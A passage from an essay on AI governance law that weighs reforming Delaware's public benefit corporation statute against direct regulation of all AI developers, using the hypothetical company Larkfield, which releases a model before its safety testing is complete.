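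Companies can also leave Delaware. Tesla's stockholders voted to move its incorporation to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package. If Delaware let its attorney general sue to enforce a PBC's mission, Larkfield could reincorporate in a state that did not, and new companies could incorporate elsewhere from the start. Requiring approval for such a move would slow Larkfield down, but only if the requirement took effect before it left. Delaware's changes to its corporation law usually take effect in August, so a bill introduced in January would give Larkfield several months to move.

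To keep AI developers from leaving, Delaware's legislature could apply the new rules immediately to existing PBCs, but that might alarm other businesses that rely on the state's predictability. It could instead make the stronger duties optional and give companies that accept them a separate label, so that investors and employees could tell the two kinds apart. This would reduce the risk of departures, but the stronger duties would not bind developers that chose the weaker version.

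Incorporation taxes and fees pay for a large part of Delaware's budget, so the state has a strong interest in attracting companies. Its main current proposal on AI would create a new type of company run by an AI agent. WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* reports that the agent could own assets and file lawsuits, and that lawmakers may consider the draft in January 2027. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, thinks the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this" because it leads the country in incorporations. Christopher Bruner, a law professor in Georgia, objects that the proposal lacks an overall plan for dealing with harm such companies might cause. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) also points to a gap in transparency.

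The draft does not prove that Delaware would reject PBC reform. The state may want both reform and the revenue from incorporations, since a reputation for empty promises could also harm it. If a Delaware PBC ignored its own safety tests and then caused a disaster, Congress might take over the regulation of such companies, which would hurt Delaware more than losing a few incorporations. But that risk is distant, whereas Delaware would lose fees and legal business as soon as a large company left.

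### Regulating every developer instead

Many critics of the benefit corporation doubt that better enforcement would be worth the effort. *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?* (Joo, 2026) quotes the law professor Michael Dorff, who considers benefit corporation statutes "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". On this view, the form can help directors who already care about a mission, but it will not make other directors care. Joo agrees but is less optimistic than Dorff about what this means for the statutes.

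Goldblatt thinks even a stricter PBC law would miss the greatest risks. Commercial pressure can weaken safety gradually, without any single decision that someone could challenge. A government can make demands that a private company is unable to refuse, and an executive can act without asking the board. Goldblatt attributes Anthropic's refusal of the Department of War's terms to its leader's willingness to risk the business rather than to its governance, because OpenAI had more elaborate governance and did not visibly resist.

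Larkfield's case would be simpler if a legislature forbade any developer to release a model above a certain capability before an approved laboratory had finished testing it. A regulator would only have to show that 1,200 requests remained. The directors' motives, their stock and the safe harbor would be irrelevant. The rule would also stop the competitor from releasing an untested model during the six weeks, which would remove Larkfield's strongest commercial reason to hurry. An amendment to the PBC statute, by contrast, would bind only companies that had chosen to be PBCs, and would give them another reason to give up that status.

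Weiss, too, thinks regulators should focus on who controls a company's money, computing power and expertise rather than on its legal form. This seems right for rules meant to protect people from dangerous models, since few people would accept a drug law that applied only to manufacturers whose charters mentioned patients.

Direct regulation would require legislators to agree on the tests, keep them current and fund a regulator able to resist the industry. They may not do so soon, and a safety rule would not enforce a company's other promises. PBC reform could fill some of that gap and make regulation easier to enforce. Goldblatt thinks corporate structure is unlikely to prevent failures but can make them visible enough for outsiders to respond. A stricter section 365 would make Larkfield's board record what the directors had heard about the remaining 1,200 requests and why they did not wait,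 which an official investigating the release would want to know.
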